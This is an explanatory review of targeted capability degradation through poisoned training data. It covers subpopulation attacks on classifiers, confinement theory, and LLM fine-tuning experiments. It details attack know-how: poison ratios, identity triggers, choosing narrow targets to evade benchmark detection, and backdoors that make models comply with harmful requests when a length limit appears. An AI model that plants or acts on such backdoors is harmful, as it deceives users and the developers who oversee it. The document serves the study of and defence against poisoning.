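# Targeted capability degradation through poisoned training data

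## What targeted degradation is and how training data can cause it

Targeted capability degradation is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the finished machine-learning model fails at chosen tasks or subjects but performs normally on everything else. A language model damaged this way might write software and explain chemistry as well as its competitors, but get tax law wrong far more often than it should.

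The first known attack in the wider family dates to 2006 and targeted simple classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Few experiments have tested targeted degradation through poisoned training data on a large language model. Much of the evidence therefore comes from related attacks, and interpreting it correctly requires distinguishing between several things that look similar.

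### How a language model learns, and where outside text gets in

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that turn text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers set the weights in stages. In pretraining, an algorithm works through an enormous collection of text in batches. After each batch, it adjusts the weights to make the tokens (words or word fragments) that actually came next more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of material. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) lists the usual sequence as pretraining, supervised learning from example answers, preference optimisation (learning from judgements about which answer is better) and reinforcement learning (learning from scores given to the model's own attempts).

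Training moves a model's weights towards whatever answer an example gives, without checking whether that answer is true. Training on wrong answers need not damage the model's other abilities, because large networks have spare capacity. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that such networks can memorise outlying or poisoned examples with little loss of performance on ordinary ones.

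People outside the companies that develop language models write most of the pretraining text. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) reports that typical training sets contain between 200 billion and 20 trillion tokens, and that most are built on Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of more than 300 billion web pages. Developers also add public code repositories, digitised books and academic papers, according to *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). Anyone who can publish on the web can contribute to this text, and no developer has enough staff to read it all.

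In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely public comments are to reach training data. They found comment sections on 3.4% of sampled pages, then simulated text extraction and filtering without posting anything on live sites. By their estimate, about 0.13% of crawled pages could carry an outsider's comment into the final training set. Even this small share could matter, because all of Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the open corpus they used for comparison, and they cite earlier work in which 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour.

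Attackers can also poison fine-tuning data. Vassilev and colleagues point out that developers often gather example answers and preference judgements from large numbers of people. Many organisations also fine-tune someone else's model again for their own purposes. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) study the case in which they do so with unvetted data from a public repository. A set of a thousand examples is small enough for a person to read, but just ten bad examples would make up 1% of it.

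### The usual goals of data poisoning

Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) classifies these attacks by which inputs the attacker wants the model to get wrong and which inputs it should handle as before.

| Kind of attack | Inputs the attacker wants to spoil | Inputs the attacker wants to spare | Trigger in the input? |
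|---|---|---|---|
| Availability attack | All of them | None | No |
| Attack on single inputs | One or a few, chosen in advance | All others | No |
| Backdoor | Any input that carries the trigger | Any input without it | Yes |
| Subpopulation attack | A whole natural group, including members the attacker has never seen | Everything outside the group | No |

An early availability attack targeted spam filters. The attackers filled their spam with words common in legitimate email until the filter began to reject legitimate email too. The best-known early backdoor, from 2017, made an image classifier misclassify any picture with a small patch added to it.

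Subpopulation attacks are broader than attacks on a single input and narrower than availability attacks, which target every input. Jagielski and colleagues describe the attacker's choice in all three cases as a filter that marks each input as inside or outside the target.

Targeted degradation spans more than one category in the table. It includes every subpopulation attack and every backdoor whose planted behaviour is poor performance. It excludes availability attacks, which degrade performance across the board, and attacks on single inputs, which are too narrow to remove a model's competence in a field. The literature uses the word "targeted" in different ways. Zhao and colleagues use it for attacks on chosen inputs, including subpopulation attacks. In *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*, Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) describe an older usage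 from classifier research, in which "targeted" means that the attacker has picked the particular wrong answer. Here the word always refers to the inputs.

### Triggers and natural conditions

An attacker who wants a model to fail at tax law can tie the failure to a trigger, such as a rare phrase, so that the model handles tax questions well unless the phrase appears. The attacker can also tie the failure to the subject itself, so that tax questions trigger it without any added phrase. Fendley and colleagues call the second method an "identity trigger", after the mathematical function that returns its input unchanged.

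The choice of condition affects who encounters the failure. If the condition is a rare phrase, almost nobody will encounter it unless the attacker gets the phrase into other people's inputs. If it is a subject such as tax law, everyone who asks about that subject is affected, and the attacker doesn't have to do anything more after training. A subject is also easier to test for, because an examiner who suspects tax law can give the model a tax exam but would have almost no chance of guessing a secret phrase.

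Sun and colleagues study trigger-free poisoning. Their poisoned models insert a chosen word or type of word, such as a country's name, whenever the task is a certain kind of creative writing, but rarely in other tasks. A poem with an unwanted country name in it may still be competent, so the experiment is much more relevant to whether a behaviour can be confined to one task than to loss of skill.

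Some triggers occur in ordinary use. *Watch Out for Your Guidance on Generation!* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tied bad behaviour to common requests about the form of an answer, such as a limit on its length. Such a request is a trigger because it is separate from the subject of the question, but users make it for their own reasons and set off the failure without the attacker's help.

### Forms of failure, and which of them are lost ability

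Strictly speaking, a model has lost an ability when its weights no longer support the task, no matter how a user words the request. Poisoning can produce several kinds of bad output that look like a lost ability to someone who sees only the model's responses.

Wrong answers and poorer reasoning come closest to a loss of capability. *BackdoorLLM* (2024), a benchmark of backdoor attacks, includes one that disrupts a model's step-by-step reasoning so that it gets math problems wrong. He et al. use the term "ability degradation" for an attack that makes reasoning or writing worse under a chosen condition. Both attacks depend on a trigger, and the same model does the task properly without it, so the ability must remain in some form. Only a failure without a trigger can be a loss in the strict sense, and even then low scores alone do not prove it.

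Gibberish and refusal are further from targeted degradation. Graf and colleagues describe an attacker who makes a model respond to certain phrases with nonsense, to keep users from getting useful answers on those topics. *BackdoorLLM* also covers targeted refusal, in which the trigger makes the model respond with a stock apology. A test would score either response as a complete failure, but a model that declines to answer a tax question may still be capable of answering it correctly.

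Training on false facts replaces a model's knowledge with wrong answers. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained models on statements that gave countries the wrong capitals. *Layer of Truth* (2025) planted false beliefs by continuing a model's pretraining on poisoned text, then restored clean internal states in the poisoned model as it ran. The model's preference for the true answer returned, with the strongest effects in the late layers of the network. This shows where the corruption is, but it does not fully settle whether the poisoned weights still hold the fact, because the repair brings in clean information from outside.

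Insecure code is an unusual case of targeted degradation because the damage looks more like a planted habit than a missing skill. A poisoned programming assistant may suggest code that runs and does what the user asked for but contains a security flaw that attackers could exploit. Ordinary programming tests could show no decline, since the damage appears only when someone measures security.

The distinction matters a good deal for repairing the model and for deciding how much an experiment on refusals or false answers about capital cities can show about lost competence, though the person with the tax question gets a useless answer either way.

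### Target damage, collateral damage and the clean control

Two quantities describe how well an attack of this kind has worked. Target damage is the rise in error on the target domain, meaning the tasks, subjects or kinds of input on which the attacker wants failure. Collateral damage is the rise in error on all other inputs. Both compare the poisoned model with a clean control, a model with the same training on the same data minus the poison. Following Jagielski and colleagues, and writing T for the target domain:

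target damage = error of poisoned model on T − error of clean control on T

collateral damage = error of poisoned model outside T − error of clean control outside T

Suppose the clean control answers 80% of questions correctly, both in tax law and elsewhere, while the poisoned model scores 50% in tax law and 79% elsewhere. Error has risen by 30 percentage points in tax law, which is the target damage, and by 1 point elsewhere, which is the collateral damage. A successful attack causes high target damage and low collateral damage.

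Studies of planted behaviour usually report two other measures. The attack success rate is the share of targeted inputs on which the planted behaviour appears, and spillover is the same share for non-target inputs. These measures work well for an inserted country name, which an unpoisoned model would almost never produce in the same place, but poorly when the planted behaviour is simply a wrong answer. In that case, the tax model has an attack success rate of 50% and a spillover of 21%, but both figures include mistakes that the clean control also makes.

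The control also matters because additional training can harm a model even without poison. Tian and Rizoiu tested this on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model trained on false capitals scored 4.39 points below its starting point. A control model trained on the true capitals, in the same positions and on the same schedule, lost nearly as much, and the 0.31-point gap between them was too small to distinguish from zero. In a second pair, a model trained on false statements about the spleen fell about 8 points, but the difference from its control was only 0.21 points. Without the controls, ordinary forgetting would have looked like an effect of the poison.

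A good control therefore matches the poisoned model closely. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) uses one with the same architecture, number of training tokens and training schedule. Sun and colleagues report that general benchmark scores changed by 1.0 point on average, but they measured the change from the original models, so the figure combines the effects of the poison and the fine-tuning.

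The poison rate, the share of the training data that is poisoned, also depends on whether one counts examples or tokens. In the same study, ten poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones made up about 1% of the examples and, in a typical set-up, 1.8% of the tokens.

### What the attacker controls, and why a narrow failure might appeal

The attacker in these studies controls only some of the training data. Jagielski and colleagues assume an attacker who can add to the training set but cannot see it or access the victim's weights. This attacker does have similar data and enough computing power to train a comparable model. Sun and colleagues also rule out any influence over the training algorithm or the order of the examples. Graf and colleagues assume a still weaker attacker, who cannot know which web pages a developer will collect.

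Model poisoning is a separate and more powerful attack, in which the attacker runs or alters the training procedure and hands over a finished model. Results from model poisoning do not carry over to an attacker who can only contribute text. The distinction is less clear in practice, because Fendley and colleagues observe that many data-poisoning papers assume the attacker knows how the victim will train.

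An attacker might choose a narrow failure over a more harmful broad one mainly because the broad one is easier to detect. Vassilev and colleagues note that availability attacks usually show up in standard performance figures. A developer who sees a new model score badly overall can withhold it. The tax model would probably pass. If one question in a hundred on a general test concerns tax law, a 30-point drop on those questions lowers the overall score by 0.3 points.

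An attacker may also choose a narrow target because it requires less poisoned data. Jagielski and colleagues observed in 2020 that availability attacks on classifiers needed control of a large part of the training data, around 10% or 20%, which no outsider could supply to a web-scale collection. Some attackers also have narrow aims, such as keeping people from getting useful answers on one topic. However, they risk being detected, because the people who rely on a model for a topic such as tax law are also the most likely to notice that its answers are wrong.

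## Theory and classifier experiments on confining errors to one group of inputs

Attackers can confine errors to one group of inputs, at least in classifiers. The most direct evidence comes from a 2020 paper by Jagielski and colleagues, which introduced the subpopulation attack. They added mislabelled examples from one group to the training data of classifiers for pictures, faces, film reviews and census records. They then counted the errors on other members of the group that neither the attacker nor the classifier had seen.

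The experiments show that a model can learn wrong answers for one group of inputs. This resembles lost ability but does not prove it, because a classifier can only choose a label from a fixed list, and the experiments did not test whether a poisoned network still held the information needed to choose the right one.

### Choosing a group that the model can tell apart

Jagielski and colleagues define the target group in two ways. Feature matching uses recorded attributes, such as a person's age, race or level of education. It suits an attacker who already has a target in mind, such as tax law. Clustering derives the groups from the data. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers, called an internal representation, and inputs that the network treats alike get similar lists. The attacker trains a stand-in network on similar data, sorts its representations into clusters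 (usually 100) and picks one cluster as the target.

Clustering usually did more damage than feature matching. On the face data, the worst-hit group lost 56 percentage points of accuracy under clustering and 40 under feature matching. Clustering on representations from deeper in the network also increased the damage. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, the five worst-hit groups lost an average of 18.7 points when the clusters came from the raw pixels and 32.7 points when they came from the last layer. The clusters match human categories only loosely. For example, one cluster of faces consisted mostly of older white men, but not entirely. An attacker who wants to target a particular subject may therefore have to accept less damage than the most vulnerable clusters allow.

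Damage stays inside a group only if the model can distinguish that group from everything else. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, explain why by writing the prediction for an image x as an average over groups:

P(label | x) = sum over groups a of P(label | x, a) × P(a | x)

The last term is the probability that the image comes from group a. Suppose one group supplies 10% of the sick patients in a training set, and someone marks 60% of that group's sick patients as healthy. If the images reveal group membership, the model learns to call the group's sick patients healthy, because most of them carry that label. If the images do not reveal it, only 6% of all sick patients are labelled healthy, so the model learns to call everyone with those symptoms sick, including patients in the mislabelled group.

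Jones and colleagues studied the effect of wrong labels in eleven pairings of a medical image collection with a patient attribute. In each, they marked 25% of one group's sick patients as healthy, to imitate biased diagnosis. They also measured how well a separate classifier could identify the group, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Where that score was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no statistically significant loss of accuracy. As the score rose above 0.9, accuracy fell more for the mislabelled group, and the other group had a significant loss in only one pairing.

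An attack on one group can also affect similar groups. Kulkarni, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, mislabelled pneumonia cases in chest X-rays from one age or sex group at a time. Missed diagnoses rose mostly in the targeted group, but they also rose among similar patients. Targeting people aged 60 to 80 also affected those aged 40 to 60, and targeting males under 20 affected females under 20 nearly as much. A language model might show the same pattern, with an attack on tax law spreading to accounting before less related subjects such as poetry.

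### The gradient account

At each training step, the algorithm computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how fast the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) would rise as each weight increased. It then moves the weights in the opposite direction. Let g_P be the gradient on the poisoned examples with their wrong labels. Let g_T and g_R be the gradients on the target group and on the rest of the data, both with correct labels. After a small step of size η on the poison, the losses change by approximately:

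change in loss on the target group ≈ −η (g_T · g_P)

change in loss on the rest ≈ −η (g_R · g_P)

The dot multiplies matching entries of the two lists and adds the results. The harm from poison is therefore confined to the target when g_T · g_P is strongly negative and g_R · g_P is close to zero. The poison's update then lines up with the update that would hurt the target and is nearly unrelated to what the other inputs depend on.

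A model with only two weights shows the difference. Let g_T = (3, 0), g_P = (−3, −0.1) and η = 0.1. The loss on the target rises by 0.9. The loss on the rest of the data rises by 0.02 if it depends only on the second weight, with g_R = (0, 2), and by 0.32 if it also depends on the first, with g_R = (1, 2).

Mislabelled members of a group meet the first condition almost automatically, because they activate the same features as correctly labelled members, but training on them moves the weights behind those features in the opposite direction. Whether they meet the second condition depends on how much the group has in common with other inputs.

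Jagielski and colleagues used the part of this account that concerns the target group to strengthen their poison. They treated the poisoned model as one training step away from the clean one, then adjusted the poisoned images so that this step would do more harm to the target. Their formula has no term for the rest of the data, and they relied on the choice of group to limit collateral damage. The adjustment raised average target damage from 8.4 to 15.5 points when training changed only the last layer of a face classifier, but lowered it from 23.5 to 18.2 points when training changed the whole network. The one-step calculation explains why confined harm is possible, but it does not reliably predict the outcome of full training in a large network.

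Another test in the same paper supports the idea that inputs with similar representations fail together. The authors ran an existing attack on sets of 30 pictures. It caused errors on 13.4% of the pictures when all 30 came from one cluster, and on 7.2% when they were picked at random from one class.

### Damage by dataset

For the main experiments, Jagielski and colleagues split each dataset into separate sets for the victim, the attacker and the final test. On CIFAR-10, the victim and the attacker each got 25,000 training images, and the test set had 10,000. The table shows results for groups found by clustering, in percentage points. The ratio is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean examples in the target group. Collateral damage is the average across attacks on the five worst-hit groups.

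| Data and task | Network | Target damage, worst group, ratio 1 | Target damage, worst group, ratio 2 | Average target damage, five worst groups, ratio 2 | Collateral damage, ratio 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, naming objects | Small | 34.8 | 53.5 | 48.0 | 1.4 |
| CIFAR-10, naming objects | Large | 73.8 | 74.2 | 62.7 | 1.3 |
| UTKFace, gender from a photo | Last layer trained | 22.2 | 55.6 | 33.5 | 0.3 |
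| UTKFace, gender from a photo | All layers trained | 50.0 | 45.5 | 43.2 | 2.9 |
| IMDB, positive or negative film review | BERT, last layers trained | 4.9 | 20.3 | 6.1 | −0.3 |
| IMDB, positive or negative film review | BERT, all layers trained | 20.4 | 50.6 | 30.3 | 0.5 |
| UCI Adult, income from census data | Small | 37.5 | 66.7 | 36.7 | 1.4 |

The largest loss, about 74 points on one CIFAR-10 group, took only 126 poisoned images, or roughly 0.5% of the training set. The film-review result is the closest of these to a modern language model. It comes from BERT, an early language model with 110 million weights, fine-tuned to judge whether a review was favourable. The worst-hit group lost about 51 points.

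These attacks are small compared with the whole dataset but very large compared with the group. At a ratio of 1, half of the group's training examples are mislabeled, and at a ratio of 2, two-thirds are. An attacker who needed the same ratio against a language model would need at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones on the chosen subject. That could be easy for an obscure topic but would be very hard for a popular one.

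Low collateral damage can still mean many errors. With 100 clusters, an average CIFAR-10 group has about 100 of the 10,000 test pictures. At a ratio of 1, accuracy in the five worst-hit groups fell by an average of 61.6 points, or about 62 extra errors in a group of that size. The 1.3 points of collateral damage is about 129 extra errors among the other 9,900 pictures. The attack therefore probably caused more errors outside the targeted group than inside it, even though the error rate rose far more inside. Some of the measured collateral damage may be ordinary variation between training runs, since poisoning appeared to improve the smaller film-review model slightly.

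The target figures also somewhat overstate the attack's effect, because the authors selected the worst-hit groups after the test. With so few test examples in each group, some of those groups will have ranked highest partly by chance. The attacker also benefited from knowing the victim's network design. When the authors formed the CIFAR-10 clusters with a different network, average damage to the five worst-hit groups at a ratio of 1 fell from 61.6 to 15.7 points.

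Feature matching selects groups that people would recognise. On the census data, poisoning reduced accuracy for Black women whose education ended with high school from 91.4% to 76.7%. On the face data, it reduced accuracy for Latino and Middle Eastern people over 60 from 100% to 60%. The face classifier received only pixels, not age or race labels, so it must have learned to represent those attributes itself.

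Poisoning generally harmed larger networks more. In the face and film-review experiments, the "small" and "large" versions were the same network, differing only in how many weights training could change. The authors suggest that more flexible models draw boundaries specific to each group, which would make a group easier to damage separately.

### Why some groups are harder to poison

Many groups were hard to poison. Even at a ratio of 2, no group fell to 0% accuracy, and the ten worst-hit groups in the smaller film-review model lost only 3.6 points on average.

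In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied why some groups are easier to attack than others, using linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a straight boundary. They attacked 12,317 groups in artificial two-dimensional data and 2,736 groups in the census data. For each group, they recorded how much poisoned data, as a share of the clean training set, was needed to make the model misclassify at least half of the group.

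When the two classes overlapped heavily, almost every group was easy to poison. In one such dataset, the hardest illustrated group to poison needed poison equal to 3.5% of the clean training set. When the classes were well separated, groups varied much more in how much poison they needed. In one such dataset, the illustrated attacks needed between about 5% and 36%.

Rose and colleagues searched for a model that got the target group wrong but otherwise fitted the clean data as closely as possible. The difference between its loss on the clean data and the clean model's loss predicted the difficulty of an attack well in both kinds of data, with a small difference meaning an easy attack. The group's size and the clean model's accuracy and loss on the group were all poor predictors. An attack is easier when the decision boundary can move across the group without affecting how neighbouring examples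 are classified. When correctly classified examples surround the group, every shift of the boundary creates errors elsewhere, and the attacker needs more poison to overcome them.

These differences are hard to guess from a description of the group. Attacking female clerical workers whom the census listed as "unmarried" required poison equal to 2% of the clean training set, or about 310 examples. Attacking those listed as "not in family" required 7%, or about 1,100. The two groups were similar in size, and the clean model classified both perfectly.

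*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extended the question to larger networks with 1,626 poisoning experiments. The researchers used census records, online comments and celebrity photographs, and reversed the labels of existing examples instead of adding new ones. With two wrong labels for every correct one in the target group, damage to that group was greater in the largest models than in the smallest, by 89% on census records, 45% on comments and 22% on photographs. With equal numbers of wrong and correct labels, the gap on photographs disappeared.

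Model size mattered most for medium-sized groups. On one such group, 314 non-toxic comments that mentioned Buddhists, the smallest BERT model lost 2 points of accuracy at the higher poisoning level and a medium-sized one lost 82. On the largest groups, all the models lost about the same amount of accuracy. Accuracy on the smallest groups fell only slightly, by an average of about 4 points on comments and 9 on photographs, apparently because the models did not generalise from a few wrong labels to the whole group.

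Damage tended to rise with group size in the experiments on comments and photographs. This seems to contradict the finding from linear models, but the two studies measured different things. Rose and colleagues counted the poisoned examples needed to reach a fixed amount of damage. Gupta and colleagues added poisoned examples in proportion to the group's size, so larger groups also received more of them.

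A group may also be easier to target when its defining features are explicit in the data. For groups making up about 3% of the training set, target damage reached about 80 points on census records, where those features are columns. It reached about 35 points on comments, where particular words mark the group, and 25 on photographs, where the model must infer features such as hair colour. Gupta and colleagues offer this explanation as a conjecture, since the datasets also differ in other ways. If they are right, a subject with its own vocabulary, such as tax law, would be easier to target than a diffuse quality such as subtle reasoning.

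### An impossibility theorem and its assumptions

Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learning algorithms have no defence against subpopulation attacks. Their Theorem 7.1 assumes that the data comes from k non-overlapping groups, that there are two possible labels, and that the algorithm knows which group each input belongs to. The algorithm gives every member of a group the same label, chosen by a majority vote of only that group's training labels, because this minimizes training errors. They call such an algorithm locally dependent.

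Under these assumptions, for any training set of n examples, there is an attack with at most n/k poisoned examples that changes the algorithm's output with probability above one half. The theorem also shows that, with probability at least 1 − exp(−wn/2), fewer than 2wn poisoned examples are enough, where w is the smallest group's expected share of the data.

In the proof, the attacker targets the group with the fewest training examples, which has at most n/k of them. The attacker adds a copy of every example in the group with its label reversed. The group then has equal numbers of each label, and nothing in the data shows which half is genuine. One more poisoned example would break the tie and turn the majority against the original answer. The second bound holds because a group of weight w has wn training examples on average and is very unlikely to have more than twice that number.

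Suppose a training set has a million examples and the smallest group has a weight of 0.0005. The group will have about 500 examples, and 2wn is 1,000, so fewer than 1,000 poisoned examples suffice, which is less than 0.1% of the training set. By the theorem, the probability that this bound fails is at most e^−250. The usual textbook form of the inequality gives about e^−167, but both are negligible. With 100 groups, the n/k bound alone would allow up to 10,000 poisoned examples, so knowing the size of the smallest group makes the estimate much tighter.

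Gupta and colleagues extended the result from the smallest group to any group, with an attack whose size grows in proportion to the group's. They also defined partly local algorithms, whose predictions for one input may differ by a limited amount from their predictions for the rest of its group. Their proof covers only fully local algorithms, though they expect nearly local ones to be vulnerable too.

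Jagielski and colleagues give two reasons why the theorem may not reflect practice. First, a real algorithm may not make one decision for a whole group. Many groups were hard to poison in their experiments, which suggests that real algorithms often don't. Second, the theorem covers only defences that work without human help. People could detect an attack with a diverse, carefully labelled set of test examples, although they would need to know which groups to include. In the paper's experiments, defences that remove unusual training examples worked inconsistently.

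Language models depart further from the theorem's assumptions. They produce text instead of choosing between two labels, so there is no simple majority for an attacker to overturn. Their subjects also overlap: a question about tax law draws on arithmetic, reading and general legal knowledge, and clean training text on all of these may counteract the poison. Earlier theory shows that nearest-neighbour methods and some linear models are locally dependent, but for neural networks in general this remains a conjecture with some experimental support. Language models may still be vulnerable, because the theorem gives only one set of conditions that guarantees vulnerability and does not rule out others.

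Subjects can act as separate groups, at least in a classifier built from a language model. Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) found in *Rapid Poison* that a poisoned safety classifier wrongly blocked 77.8% of harmless queries in the targeted subjects and 4.7% of those in other subjects.

### Telling planted features from natural ones

The theorem implies that a defender cannot tell genuine labels from reversed ones. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) similarly argue that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a feature already in the data.

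They support the argument with examples, not a formal proof. In one, they pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The trained model then tended to classify other objects as cats when a hat appeared in the picture. They had not changed the labels, so every label in the training set was still correct, and cats in hats are unusual but plausible. In another, they left the training data unchanged. Adding a tennis ball to a picture was enough to make an ordinary ImageNet model classify the picture as "tennis ball". There would be no principled reason for a detection method to flag the hats as an attack but not the tennis balls.

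Every detection method therefore depends on some assumption, and an attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. Some methods assume that poisoned examples stand apart in the network's internal representations, but an attacker can design examples that blend in. Others assume that the trigger is small, but an attacker can use a larger one, such as a hat. Still others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean inputs, but they may help when their labels are correct.

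Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They measure a feature's strength by how much the model's output on examples with that feature changes when the training set gains one more such example. They ran eight experiments on CIFAR-10, training 100,000 models on random subsets of the data for each. The assumption held from the start in seven. In the remaining experiment, 5% of the pictures carried the trigger, which was so many that one more made almost no difference, and the trigger's measured strength was close to zero until they trained on smaller subsets.

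Subpopulation attacks differ from the hat example because their labels are false, and someone who knows the subject can check them. The argument applies only to a defender who has nothing but the training data. Such a defender would find a subpopulation attack especially hard to recognise, because the group is a natural part of the data. Rare groups can also be strong features without any attack. Khaddaj and colleagues give the example of a rare dog breed, where the model's accuracy on that breed improves quickly as pictures are added. A search for strong features could therefore flag correctly labelled examples of a rare group along with poisoned ones, and removing the correct ones would make the model worse on that group.

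## Fine-tuning experiments on language models

The "ability degradation" attack of He and colleagues is the fine-tuning experiment on language models closest to targeted degradation. It makes a model perform poorly at a chosen skill when the prompt includes an ordinary request, such as a limit on the answer's length.

### A skill that fails on an ordinary request

He et al. attacked two skills, step-by-step mathematics and writing, in three models: GPT-3.5-turbo, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They measured mathematics on GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and writing on tasks from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers a judge model marks out of 10. Poisoned examples made up 5% of the fine-tuning examples, and each paired a request of the targeted kind with a deliberately poor answer. The attacker had no access to the model and no control over the rest of the training.

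Without the request, the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones in mathematics and slightly worse in writing. With the request, their mathematics scores fell sharply, and their writing scores fell less, but still clearly. These results appear only as bar charts, so exact figures for the targeted damage are not available.

Another attack in the same paper better shows how reliably such a request can work as a switch. It used the same method to make the three models comply with harmful requests when the user limited the length of the answer. With about 100 of the 2,000 fine-tuning examples poisoned (5%), GPT-3.5-turbo complied with 92.9% of harmful requests that included the limit, Llama with 84.2% and Mistral with 94.0%. Without the limit, each model complied with less than 4%. When the limit was included, the models complied with between 38% and 60% of harmful requests at a 1% poison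 rate, and between 8% and 26% at 0.5%. Requests for a set number of sentences or paragraphs, for the active voice or for an answer in French also worked as conditions. These figures may overstate how effectively an attacker could degrade a model's mathematical ability, because fine-tuning removes refusals very easily.

The attack on abilities also had a side effect. He and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the broad multiple-choice exam, after each attack:

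| Poison rate (share of examples) | MMLU after the ability attack | MMLU after the safety attack |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 72.6 | 72.6 |
| 1% | 72.0 | 72.3 |
| 5% | 70.6 | 71.5 |
| 10% | 67.2 | 69.1 |

The score fell by 2.0 points at a 5% poison rate and 5.4 points at 10%. The safety attack lowered it by 1.1 and 3.5 points at the same rates, so more than half of the drop may come from fine-tuning on any poison of this type, and the rest from training on poor answers in particular. The authors do not say whether the initial model had any clean fine-tuning, so the share due to ordinary forgetting is unknown. Scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, hardly changed.

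Because the condition is a request and not a subject, the experiment does not show that an attacker could make a model fail at tax law in general. It also does not show that the model lost a skill, since the skill is intact without the request. He and colleagues do not report whether a model poisoned to fail at mathematics under the condition also fails at history or translation under it. A length limit can lower mathematics scores even in a clean model by leaving it less room to write out its working. The authors do not say whether the clean models faced the same condition as the poisoned ones, or which condition they used in the ability tests.

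In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace, Shen and Klein (2023) fine-tuned a family of models called Tk-Instruct on data that included as few as 100 poisoned examples. When a chosen phrase appeared in the input, the models gave degenerate output (text too broken to use) on hundreds of tasks they had not seen in training. The failure was not limited to one skill. In a later experiment, He and colleagues limited the failure to a single skill and triggered it with something users ordinarily ask for instead of an odd phrase.

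### Keeping a behaviour inside one task

PoisonForge, a benchmark by Sun and colleagues, tests poisoning in which the task itself, rather than a separate trigger, sets off the unwanted behavior. They added ten poisoned examples of poem writing to 1,000 clean examples of 20 other tasks, then fine-tuned 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The poisoned poems contained a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. They then measured how often the models inserted such a word into new poems and into responses to 50 unrelated tasks.

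With the most effective of 16 configurations for each model, attack success exceeded 70% on 11 of the 12 models and reached a high of 91.5%. An attacker might not choose that configuration, and average success across all configurations was 38.8%. Spillover, meaning insertion of the words in unrelated tasks, averaged 0.47% and never exceeded 6.6% in any configuration. Before fine-tuning, the models never inserted the words in those tasks.

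Some of the models learned a general rule. In one configuration, the ten poisoned poems contained seven different years, but the trained models used an average of 39. The models did not generalise this way with people's names. Although any name from a long list counted as a success, the success rate was only 12.7%, and the models mostly repeated names from the poisoned examples. Ten examples can therefore teach a simple, well-defined rule such as "mention a year", but a much looser rule such as "get tax law wrong" may need many more.

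The experiment shows that a few examples can teach a model a behaviour for one kind of task, but not that they can make the model fail at it. A model can add a year to a poem without losing any knowledge, but to fail at a task it has to stop giving an answer that it would otherwise get right.

The attack was also easier because the clean training data contained no poem writing, so every example of the target task was poisoned. In a real dataset, clean examples of the same task would compete with the poisoned ones. The choice of task helped too, since a model writing a poem can add almost anything. The attack's success rate fell from 38.8% on poems to 22.0% on stories that expand a short summary, and to 12.3% on stories built around given facts. Sun and colleagues did not test tasks with a single correct answer, such as mathematics or multiple-choice questions, which leave even less room for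 additions.

Success also depended on how the victim trained the model. Most of the experiments used LoRA, which saves compute by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of added ones. In a comparison on three models, average success was 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% when training changed all the weights. The paper suggests that LoRA concentrates the effect of the poison in fewer weights. However, the LoRA runs also used a learning rate (the size of each training step) ten times higher, which could explain some of the gap. Success also fell from 38.6% to 17.7% when the models learned to predict the instructions as well as the answers.

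Poisoning can affect only the target task even when the poisoned examples come from a different task. In *Thought-Transfer*, Chaudhari, Rathbun and colleagues (2026) poisoned reasoning traces, the written steps a model produces between a question and its answer. In the main experiments, they altered the traces of ten chemistry problems in a set of 1,000 examples and left every question and final answer unchanged. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B, an open model, on the set. In a separate test, they altered 200 of 20,000 programming examples.

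| Planted behaviour | Subject of the poisoned examples | Subject of the test questions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending a fictional textbook | Chemistry | Chemistry study materials | 79.0% |
| Giving a false account of a chemical concept | Chemistry | Chemistry | 43.0% |
| Recommending a brand of privacy software | Chemistry | Online privacy | 69.0% |
| Overstating what such software protects against | Chemistry | Online privacy | 22.0% |
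| Importing the wrong software library | Various programming tasks | Collecting data from websites | 98% |

The carry-over in Thought-Transfer was deliberate, so it need not conflict with PoisonForge, where the planted behaviour almost never appeared outside its task. The attacker chose online privacy as the target and inserted reasoning about it into the chemistry traces. In the two tests where both the poison and the target were in chemistry, the planted behaviour never appeared on other subjects, such as physics. Chaudhari and colleagues do not report the same check for the privacy tests. Together, the two studies suggest that an attacker can choose both where a behaviour appears and where the poison sits. A developer who reviewed only the tax-law examples in a dataset could miss poison aimed at tax law but placed in other examples.

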